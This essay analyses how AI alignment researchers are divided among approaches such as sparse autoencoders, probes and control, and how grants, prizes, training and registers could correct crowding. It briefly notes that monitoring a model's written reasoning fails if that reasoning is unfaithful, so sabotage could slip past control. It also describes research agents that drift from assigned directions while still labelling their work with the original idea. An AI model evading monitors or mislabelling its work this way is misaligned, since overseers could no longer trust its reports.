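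Paper counts also treat every paper as equal. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used a language model to find and summarise close to 4,000 papers, and concluded that most were not substantive. It describes most authors as trying to publish novel papers that other academics will cite. That is one newcomer's opinion, but it matches the worry that a popular approach offers many small claims to priority. The database can't settle how attention is divided, because it grew from about 350 papers by adding work that cited at least three of them. It therefore favours approaches that were well represented at the start and under-represents blog posts.

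Funding is harder still to use, because an effective number computed from the grants in the *Genealogy* would mostly measure how funders label them. The *Genealogy* records about $764 million in itemised grants, of which about $326 million went to field-building, such as fellowships and new funds, and so to no particular approach. It attributes only about $1 million to interpretability, which accounts for a quarter of the outputs in Arb's list. General support grants to an organisation may pay for interpretability without being labelled as such, and companies pay their own interpretability teams. A single grant can also distort a year's figures. Of the $43.2 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety in 2017, $30 million was general support for OpenAI.

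### What the public counts leave out

The largest gap in the data is unpublished work inside companies. Arb uses only public information and admits that its counts are off by an unknown factor. The companies might, for example, have another 300 unpublished results. If all of them were on black-box methods, the effective number for the seven headings would fall from 4.5 to 3.2. If all were on having AI systems solve alignment, it would rise to 4.8. The public figure could therefore be too high or too low.

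Stated priorities don't fill this gap. Arb finds no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything. It can also be hard to tell from published work how much effort went into it. Much of OpenAI's public safety work is in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models, which run to 60 pages.

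The counts don't show a trend in concentration either. The number of links in Arb's reviews rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, partly because the field grew and partly because Arb searched harder. Arb also redrew the agendas, so a year-to-year change in the effective number could come entirely from the reviewers' choices. Measuring a trend would require applying one set of categories to every year and counting people as well as papers.

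### How one approach rose and lost favour

A single approach is easier to track than the whole field. Sparse autoencoders, for example, became popular in interpretability very quickly, and then some of their main users turned away from them.

A language model represents ideas as patterns of activity across its artificial neurons, and one neuron usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild this activity from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept, such as deception, so that a monitor could watch for it.

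In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in language models. A team at Anthropic published a similar result in October. In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind listed its two main goals as scaling the method to larger models and doing more basic science on it. Others proposed new designs, and researchers got the method to work on some of the largest models.

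They were slower to check whether the features were useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025) remarked that there were surprisingly few negative results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used the features to build probes, simple classifiers that detect a property of a text from a model's internal activity. These probes did not consistently beat ordinary ones that used the activity directly, even in difficult conditions where the features should have helped. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising results that vanished once they found a strong method to compare with. They add that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win.

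Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well sparse autoencoders detect harmful intent in users' requests that differ from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which need much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two negative findings are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

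Researchers did not abandon sparse coding. It had 44 outputs in the year to November 2025, more than any other agenda except red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses. Judging by their titles, at least eight of the 44 test or question the method, so the high count partly reflects people checking earlier claims. Doubts have continued into 2026, when Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data whose true features they knew and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

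### Whether people left because of the crowd

An effective incentive against crowding would have moved researchers to other topics while sparse autoencoders still looked promising, once each newcomer could expect less from joining. Some signs suggest that newcomers had begun to add less. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that newer designs reconstructed a model's activations more accurately, but warns that this accuracy may be a poor guide to their usefulness. If so, a researcher arriving in 2024 could publish a design with a better score that added little anyone could use, and the credit she could expect would have fallen less than her marginal contribution.

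However, nobody measured what each additional researcher contributed, and before the tests of 2025 few people could have known that the gains weren't useful. Google DeepMind's team cited evidence about the method, not the number of people using it, as its reason for changing direction. Kitcher's high-minded chemists, who ignore crowding, would also leave crystallography if they learned that its ceiling was lower than they had thought. The team's decision is therefore no evidence that credit discourages crowding. Better evidence would come from asking people who entered interpretability in 2024 whether they avoided sparse autoencoders because so many others were using them.

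It's also unclear whether too many people worked on the approach. Its 44 outputs are 6% of Arb's total and 22% of those in interpretability, and the effective number of agendas within interpretability is about 9. No comparable count exists for 2024, when enthusiasm was probably higher. If the approach needed a critical mass before anyone could judge it, concentrating on it for a year or two and then moving on may have been close to the best plan, as in Hong's search problem.

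Researchers seem to have neglected the comparison with simple probes, which needed few people and could have come earlier. The priority rule gives little credit for such checks. Smith and colleagues released their findings informally because they did not think them a good fit for a paper. Without informal release, the negative result might have stayed private.

### Rivals or layers of protection

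The calculations so far assume that approaches compete for one prize, but many alignment researchers see their methods as parts of a combined defence. Arb Research says one purpose of activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity, is to add another layer to a bundle of partial methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides part of the field into specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it works, which are tasks that don't compete with each other.

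How much this changes the best split depends on how the parts combine. Suppose either of two layers is enough to stop a harmful action, and they fail independently. The chance that at least one works then has the same formula as the chance that at least one of two independent rivals succeeds, so with the molecule's figures the best split is again 58 to 42. Credit can still spread people across the layers, as long as the credit for each layer is limited and a crowd has to share it.

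Now suppose that both parts must work, as when a specification is useless without a way to verify it. The chance of success is the product of the two return functions:

p₁(1 − exp(−k₁n)) × p₂(1 − exp(−k₂(N − n))).

The ceilings multiply the whole expression, so they no longer affect the best split. If both parts have the same k, the community should divide equally between them, even if one part is much less likely to succeed. Herding is now disastrous because a part that nobody works on is certain to fail.

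But if the parts need different amounts of work, the best split can have a low effective number. If both ceilings are 1 and k is 0.02 for the first part and 0.2 for the second, the first needs about 35 people to reach half its ceiling and the second needs between three and four. The best split of 100 people is then 81 to 19, which has an effective number of only 1.44 and a 0.784 chance of success. A planner who split them equally to raise the effective number to 2 would lower the chance of success to 0.632.

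Competition for credit would do the same harm here. Suppose the two parts carry prizes of equal size, and if the whole system works, one person from each group wins the prize for their part. Everyone then has a reason to join the smaller group until the groups are the same size. This competition reduced crowding among rivals, but here it would draw people away from the part that needs them most.

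Alignment research contains both kinds of relationship. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes were rivals when researchers used them to detect harmful intent, since a monitor could use whichever worked better. Interpretability and AI control are closer to layers. So the effective number is most useful within a single job that several methods could do. Across jobs, looking for necessary work that has too few people is more informative, however large the other groups are.

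Layers can fail together, just as rival approaches can. Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning accurately reflects how the model reaches its decisions. If it doesn't, a control scheme that relies on such monitoring to catch sabotage would fail too, although Arb counts the two as separate agendas.

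## Choosing a way to spread researchers over approaches

Kitcher left the division of labor to individual scientists because no monarch directs science. Viola thinks this overlooks the organisations that pay, train and hire scientists. A funder can make model-building more attractive to a chemist, even if it can't order the chemist to do it. His example is the Human Brain Project, a European Commission project that set out to simulate a brain on computers, starting from single neurons. In July 2014 nearly 800 European scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission not to neglect research that starts from what the brain does. Viola compares the dispute to Kitcher's example of choosing between model-building and crystallography, except that the Commission largely settled this one through its funding.

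An organisation that wants a better division of labor can pay for neglected work in advance, offer a prize, train newcomers differently, move a whole team, publish who is working on what, or assign the work directly. Each of these corrects a different failure.

### Paying for neglected work in advance

A grant can work even where the winner's colleagues share the credit, because the researcher gets it whether or not her approach succeeds. In the molecule example, all 100 chemists stayed on crystallography when each colleague of the winner got 2% of the winner's credit. Suppose anyone who builds models also gets a salary or equipment worth 0.64% of the winner's credit. The stable split is then 55 to 45, and the community's chance of success rises from 0.497 to 0.736.

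Doubling that benefit would draw 83 people into model-building and lower the chance to 0.582. A funder can avoid this by offering only 45 grants, since a 46th chemist would then gain nothing by switching.

The largest calls for alignment proposals work roughly this way. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. One area was finding the features a model represents, with a focus on methods other than sparse autoencoders, to draw researchers away from what was already the most widely studied method.

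But Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) didn't treat the 21 areas in its call equally. It marked eight as favourites, four of them in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to break another's safeguards. It set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It told applicants with a choice to avoid those three, although it also thought that perhaps no existing approach would be enough for superintelligence. A high bar makes sense if weak proposals are common in those areas. Still, researchers competing for credit also neglect long shots, so here the grants do little to correct that neglect.

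The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. It arranged them as questions for particular disciplines. CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025) lists these disciplines, which include complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science.

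AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make its results easier to predict.

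Asking for proposals by discipline probably makes it cheaper to attract new people. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser 2024), a review of the economics of research funding, reports Kyle Myers's finding that researchers are much more likely to apply for topic-specific grants from the US National Institutes of Health when the topic resembles their earlier work. Such calls therefore need more money than open ones to attract the same number of applications. An economist who can contribute as an economist doesn't have to move as far from her earlier work. But she may be paid for work she would have done anyway under another name, and a list of awards can't show how often that happens.

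Funding also has to last, because someone deciding whether to leave a popular approach for one grant will want to know who might fund their work afterwards. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards in February 2026 and promised a second round. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

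### How selection rules change what people propose

Grants can also preserve crowding. Suppose a funder divides its budget among approaches in proportion to the money that applicants request. The most crowded approach gets the most money, and applicants have the same chance of funding in every approach, so nobody gains by moving to a less crowded one. If each approach has a fixed budget instead, every additional applicant to the popular approach lowers the chances of the other applicants to it, much as in Kitcher's lottery.

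The European Research Council used the proportional rule from 2007. Carnehl and colleagues, drawing on work by Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani, describe a further problem with this rule. In fields where reviewers judge erratically, weak applicants have a better chance, so more of them apply and the field's budget grows. After the Council changed its rule in 2014 to let applications in one domain affect budgets in another, money moved on average toward panels whose reviewers agreed less.

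Carnehl and colleagues think that fields where reviewers judge proposals erratically should get less money, other things being equal, because funders have trouble finding the good proposals. This conflicts with diversification. Reviewers may disagree most about an approach because few of them have worked on it.

Reviewers can also end an unpopular project too soon. According to Viola's summary of Strevens's 2013 argument, a project's progress often can't be measured objectively for several years, so other scientists have to judge it. If they underrate unpopular projects, those projects may lose funding before they produce results, and researchers who foresee this will avoid such projects.

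Gustavo Manso's model, which Carnehl and colleagues also review, suggests that a funder who wants a researcher to choose a risky project over a safe one should tolerate early failure and reward long-run success. By contrast, the Challenge Fund for AI security research, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, usually pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on milestones. These rules protect public money, but they suit work whose progress is predictable. Longer grants may not be enough to encourage riskier projects. In a survey of US professors, they did so only among those with long-term job security, which independent alignment researchers rarely have.

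Some funders have tried drawing lots among applicants. A lottery among proposals that meet a minimum standard would give an unfamiliar approach the same chance as a familiar one and save reviewers time. But Carnehl and colleagues find the case for lotteries mixed, because applicants have less reason to improve a good proposal if luck decides which ones are funded.

### Whether funders form a herd of their own

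A few funders with the same tastes could concentrate researchers on the same approaches more than competition for credit does. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Other funders have grown since. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the total on the website of Longview, which advises donors, rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million by June 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026.

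More funders help only if they judge independently. Suppose ten funders each support ten of the 100 chemists, and each puts all ten on the method it thinks best. Each funder has a 30% chance of preferring model-building. If they decide independently, the community's average chance of success is 0.695. If they all follow one adviser with the same 30% chance, every chemist works on the same method and the average drops to 0.437. A single funder that splits its money 55 to 45 between the methods does better still, with a 0.736 chance of success.

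There are signs of both in alignment. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, back the Alignment Project, but applicants go through a single selection process. AISI and Open Philanthropy admit that their lists reflect what their own people know. AISI's list has the most detail on scalable oversight and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, because its teams and collaborators had worked on them.

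Yet the two lists differ in emphasis. Open Philanthropy favoured experiments on current models, while AISI sought theorists in other disciplines. The AI Safety Fund issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports awards of more than $5 million to 11 groups. These funders don't seem to be all backing the same approaches, though losing one of them could leave an approach with no obvious source of money.

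### Prizes for neglected problems

A prize, which the funder pays only if somebody succeeds, suits researchers who can afford to do the work but would get too little credit for it. When model-building had a ceiling of only 0.05, no prize seeker would try it. If the prize for finding the structure by model-building were slightly more than twice as large, the first chemist would switch. A prize about 4.9 times as large would produce the best split, 73 to 27. This is the same remedy as Kleinberg and Oren's extra credit for lesser projects.

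Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model in which general grants make research somewhat more novel but cannot produce moonshots, which require prizes or grants for specific topics. A prize also needs a clear criterion for winning, and nobody could write one for "solving alignment". The Wolfskehl Prize, by contrast, was announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles received it in 1997 once mathematicians had accepted his proof.

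Organisers of alignment prizes have therefore rewarded smaller achievements. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. The Center's researchers tested each idea by looking for a case where it would fail. They received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes, including 32 main prizes, but nobody solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, was for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Eleven tasks won prizes, all of them third prizes.

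These contests brought many people to a narrow question for a short time. That is useful if the question is neglected, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed what they worked on afterwards.

The need for a clear result also affects which subjects get prizes. Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to other sources of money, including an AISI bounty for new evaluations and agent tools, and SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks. Evaluations already made up about a quarter of the outputs in Arb's review. Prizes may therefore add people to a popular area because its results are easy to specify. A large prize may also make researchers rush, as structural biologists do, though scoop protection could reduce this.

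### Training newcomers

Grants and prizes both usually rely on people changing what they do. Viola objects that Kitcher's chemists switch methods freely, whereas real ones need new equipment and months of training. He concludes that a community wanting several approaches should train people in different ways from the start, for example by making doctoral programmes less alike.

The gain can come quickly. Suppose all 100 chemists use crystallography, and every year the ten oldest retire and ten newcomers arrive, all trained in model-building. The community's chance of success rises from 0.497 to 0.612 after one year and to 0.718 after three, although nobody has switched methods. The people running the training programme then have to notice when there are enough model-builders, or too many chemists will end up using that method instead.

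Hiring can undo efforts to spread researchers over approaches. Viola points out that a professor committed to one method will later judge candidates for other posts, and is unlikely to choose a committed opponent of that method. A method with an early majority can therefore keep it through hiring, even if the credit system does not favor it.

Refine was an attempt to recruit people for unusual approaches to alignment. Adam Shimi ran it for one cohort in 2022 at Conjecture, an alignment company. Participants were meant to develop their own conceptual ideas instead of joining an established agenda. One of them, Tamsin Leake, later started Orthogonal, an organisation that works on mathematical theories of agents and their goals. She might have done so without Refine, and one small cohort can't show whether such programmes usually work. But it does suggest that newcomers with unusual ideas are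 hard to support, because they have no experienced colleagues working on the same idea and, once the programme ends, need an employer or funder who will take it seriously.

Training people to find neglected work may be easier than training them to invent it. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements in which trainees assess how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are, try to interest researchers in them, and draft sections of future calls for proposals. Their work is closer to asking where one more person would add the most than to asking which approach is best.

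### Moving a whole team

None of this helps much if an approach needs a critical mass of researchers and people join one at a time. Someone who can move a whole team, like Kitcher's laboratory heads, can reach that critical mass. A funder can do the same by making one large grant instead of many small ones.

Suppose a funder can pay for 60 researchers and has ten equally promising approaches to choose from, only one of which can work. Under Kitcher's S-shaped return function, if each approach needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, putting six on each brings all ten to about 10% of their ceilings. Putting 30 on each of two brings both to their ceilings and nearly doubles the total chance of success. If the first people to join an approach add the most, as in the simpler function with k = 0.05, putting six on each gives a total chance of success about two thirds higher than putting 30 on each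 of two.

The Alignment Project's 60 awards look more like the thin spread. Its grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000, enough for a few people for a few years. Some went to existing teams, such as LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio that is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund new organisations, but warned that these grants would face a higher bar. This is understandable because a failed organisation costs much more than a failed project, but the higher bar also makes approaches with a large critical mass the hardest to start.

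### Publishing who is working on what

A register of current projects addresses a different problem: researchers don't know how many others are taking their approach. When each of the 100 prize-seeking chemists could see only 20 people, that ignorance alone kept them all on crystallography.

Alignment has parts of such a register. Shallow Review, the website for Arb's review, has an entry for each agenda. The entry on *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, for instance, explains why the work might help and names some of the people doing it. Entries can also make neglect easy to see. The one on proving that a safety process would work if it had enough resources lists only four papers. But papers appear after people have chosen their projects, and someone choosing now needs to know what others have just started.

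The companies' lists don't fill this gap. Anthropic has published a collection of open problems, but says it isn't a list of what the company is working on. AISI's research agenda is more useful because it describes AISI's current priorities and the collaborations it wants, but it covers only one organisation.

Funders could publish better information at little cost by counting the applications they receive for each approach, without naming applicants. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project, for example, record what hundreds of groups wanted to do next, including many whose work will never appear as a paper. A count would show newcomers which approaches were becoming crowded without revealing anyone's idea.

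A register can mislead researchers if they treat it as a list of promising topics, because it makes it easier to see and copy what others are doing. It can also lead everyone to leave a crowded topic at once. Carnehl and colleagues suggest that a grant may work as a commitment by showing that its holder has the resources to investigate a topic, which might deter others. A register entry takes little effort, so a team that wants to deter others could claim several topics it never intends to work on.

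### Assigning the work

An employer can ignore credit and assign researchers to approaches directly. The structural-genomics groups, for example, worked on neglected proteins because that was their task. Of the real arrangements, this is the closest to Kitcher's monarch, and how well it works depends on how well the person in charge judges the approaches.

Automated researchers, meaning AI agents that plan and run experiments, are much easier to assign to approaches than human researchers are. They have no careers to protect, and moving an agent from one method to another is easy compared with retraining a crystallographer. Someone running 100 agents can tell 55 to use one method and 45 to use the other. Assignment is also more necessary with agents, because copies of one model that receive the same instructions are likely to rank approaches in much the same way, like the chemists in Kitcher's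 example who all read the evidence alike.

But agents given different instructions may not do different work. An agent told to explore an unusual idea can drift back to a familiar method while still labeling its work with the original idea. To check for this, one could run equal numbers of agents with and without assigned directions on the same budget, then count the distinct methods in their code and compare the results. Even if the methods differ, copies of the same model may share a mistaken assumption that makes all of them fail. Using several models, or having people choose some of the directions, would reduce that risk.

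### Which instrument to use first

Suppose a field has both problems that people suspect in alignment. Credit is diffuse, with each colleague of a winner getting 2% of the winner's credit, and each of the 100 chemists can see only 20 people. All of them use crystallography.

A perfect register and giving the whole prize to one winner would work only together, and either reform alone would change nothing. With as much shared credit as there is now, the chemists would stay even if they could see everyone. If one winner took the whole prize but chemists still saw only 20 people, they would stay because they would underestimate how crowded their approach is.

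Grants work without either of them. They have to be larger, about 0.9% of the winner's credit instead of 0.64%, because the chemists don't realise how crowded crystallography is. Any number of model-builders from 30 to 60 gives a chance of success of at least 0.717, so the funder needs only a rough survey that identifies the nearly empty approaches to begin. The funder should therefore offer a fixed number of funded places first, grouped into teams where an approach seems to need a critical mass. It can then build the register, partly from the applications.

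If most researchers ask where they would contribute most, a register should instead come first. These researchers would leave a crowded approach without being paid to, as long as they knew it was crowded, and a register would cost far less than paying them.

The funder could check whether the grants changed which approaches researchers worked on by following the applicants it nearly chose, which in AISI's case are the 41 teams it shortlisted but didn't fund. If most of them did the same work with other money, the grants changed little. If they went back to popular approaches while the funded teams stayed on neglected ones, the grants probably made a difference, although AISI also judged the funded proposals to be better, which could explain some of the gap. The comparison would be most convincing between proposals just above and just below the funding cutoff, a year or two after the money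 had run out.
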